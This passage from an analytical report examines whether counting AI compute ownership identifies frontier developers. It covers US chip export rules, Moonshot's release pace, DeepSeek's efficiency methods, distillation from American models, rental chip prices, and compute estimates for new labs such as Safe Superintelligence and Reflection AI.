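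Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun asking American companies to take the place of the centers' Chinese customers.

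If the rule works, a count of owners will become more accurate for China, because Chinese developers will have little computing power beyond the chips they own. If those developers evade the rule, for example by renting through companies that hide the real customer, the count will become even less reliable than it is now.

#### Moonshot's next releases as a test

People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually takes six months between major releases, and could take a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Outsiders can test whether capacity limits the company by checking whether its releases slow down after February 2027.

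Moonshot's next release may not settle the question. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so at the old pace its successor would be due around January, and Moonshot could finish training it before the February deadline. The model after that, due in mid-2027, would be more informative.

Even then, a delay could have another cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for competitors to train on their models' outputs. According to one of the newspaper's sources, Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of those safeguards. The same source said the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot may face both problems. A release on schedule would not show that capacity is unimportant if the US government grants licenses or Moonshot finds chips elsewhere.

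Huawei's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek already serves users of its V4.1 Flash model on them, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that it has published the code for doing so. Training is harder than serving users, but DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its V5 model in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that works, losing rented Nvidia chips would matter less to Chinese developers.

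### How developers follow with less computing power

Developers who trail the leaders need less computation because they only have to match earlier, smaller training runs. The largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so today's largest run uses about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest of seven months ago. This saving is too small to explain how developers with a small fraction of the leaders' chips stay within half a year of them, so other savings must account for the rest.

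#### Better algorithms

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. V3 therefore uses about one-eighteenth of its parameters to process each token, while the rest still add to what it can store.

The design wastes chips if some experts get most of the tokens, because the chips holding the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a different solution. Each expert has a small adjustment to its score, which the training software lowers after a step if the expert was overloaded and raises if it was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

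DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was still traveling between them. The scheduling mattered more for DeepSeek than for American developers because its H800 chips had slower links.

Better algorithms can help a developer lead, as long as its competitors don't have them. DeepSeek published its methods, so a competitor could apply them to a cluster many times larger. When every developer knows an algorithm, they all save computation, and the one with the most chips is still ahead.

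#### Cheaper chips

One GB200 is as fast as 2.5 H100s, so a cluster as fast as the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 would now need only about 800 chips. But renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a Liquid Compute index cited by The Business Times. That is about $2.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with the $2 that DeepSeek assumed two years earlier. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's price was an assumption, but it suggests that strong demand has canceled out the gain from faster hardware for renters.

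Faster chips mainly help followers. The largest buyers usually get each new generation first, so the leaders have already used it for a while by the time a smaller developer can afford it.

#### Published methods

A developer that reads about a successful method can skip many of the experiments behind it. OpenAI spent far more on this kind of research in 2024 than on its final training runs. Even without a paper, developers that are behind can learn from a released model that a goal is achievable and roughly where to look. scaling01 gives this as one reason Chinese models have improved so fast.

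Published work can also help a leading developer, especially one with enough chips to test it at a larger scale, but it can't put anyone ahead of competitors who read the same paper.

#### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps only developers that are behind. A company can distill its own models, as DeepSeek did with R1, but it first has to pay to train the stronger model.

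Nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such attempts to Chinese labs. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since about autumn 2025, even though their developers have fewer chips, and suggests distillation as one possible cause. Training for well-known benchmarks could produce the same pattern. The reported delay to GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence, though the report comes from one unnamed person. Blocking American outputs would not have delayed Z.ai if it could do as well without them.

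Kimi K3's uneven results may be another clue. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best models did in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. That would make sense if American safeguards block the outputs a follower would need to copy. But Moonshot may just have put more effort into coding and design, which more customers pay for.

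### New labs that rent modest capacity

Several well-funded startups also have too few chips to appear in a capacity-based count. Most disclose little, so FutureSearch has to estimate their capacity from their contracts and funding.

| Company | What is known of its computing power |
|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Google Cloud has been its main supplier since April 2025, amount undisclosed |
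| Discovery Loop | Google reportedly supplies it for at least the first year, amount undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tens to perhaps a few hundred megawatts under contract, plus a plan for at least 1 GW with Nvidia |
| Reflection AI | 80 to 120 MW under two contracts |
| AMI Labs | Nothing disclosed |

Safe Superintelligence's funding sets a rough limit on how much computing power it can rent. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, $3 billion would rent about 170,000 H100e for one year, with nothing left for staff. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about half the money. The company could therefore afford one frontier run, but not the research that leading labs do before one, unless it has raised more since or Google charges it much less than that rate.

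Discovery Loop's founders include Jeff Dean and Quoc Le, and Google both invests in the company and supplies it. Founders this experienced may waste fewer experiments, but the company launched in August 2026 and is too new to judge by its models.

Reflection AI's computing power can be estimated from its contracts. FutureSearch assumes that a GB300 chip needs about 3.1 kW, including cooling and its share of other equipment. At that rate, 80 to 120 MW would run 26,000 to 39,000 chips, or about 65,000 to 98,000 H100e. That is at least 30 times the size of the cluster used to train DeepSeek-V3, yet Reflection was not among the top ten developers on Epoch AI's September index. Thinking Machines was tenth, about 11 months behind.

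An analyst searching by name could confuse AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, with AM Intelligence Labs, an unrelated division of an Indian energy group. The analyst could then wrongly credit LeCun's company with the 1 GW computing site that AM Intelligence Labs plans by late 2027.

### Whether capacity matters less than the count assumes

These cases may mean that the count exaggerates the importance of chips. Three of the eight developers near the frontier in September were from China, which had about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Google owned about five times as much as all Chinese companies combined, and its best model was level with Moonshot's. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If developers needed 1 million H100e to come close to the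 frontier, few of those Chinese developers should exist.

The other reading is that developers with more computing power stay ahead of those with less, as one would expect from counting clusters. Since 2023, every model to set a new record on Epoch AI's index has been American. The best Chinese model has trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Developers with fewer chips have come close many times in those three years but have not taken the lead.

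The second reading fits the evidence better. Much of what helps followers get close to the frontier, above all distillation and published methods, depends on another developer having gone first. The gap between released models probably also understates the real gap, because leading American labs keep some of their best models private. A developer such as Moonshot also had more computing power than a count of owners would show.

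A developer can get within half a year of the frontier with much less than 1 million H100 equivalents of computing power, so a count with that threshold will miss competitors that matter to customers and to anyone worried about misuse. Having more chips doesn't guarantee a lead either, as Google and Meta show.

The American record is also weaker evidence for the importance of computing capacity than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money, more experienced researchers and more users to learn from than most Chinese developers, and any of these could explain part of their lead. The new US rule mainly changes access to chips, so Moonshot's pace in 2027 could help separate the effect of chips from that of these other advantages. A developer with a few hundred thousand H100e would cast more serious doubt on the count if it took first place on a broad index and held it for several months.
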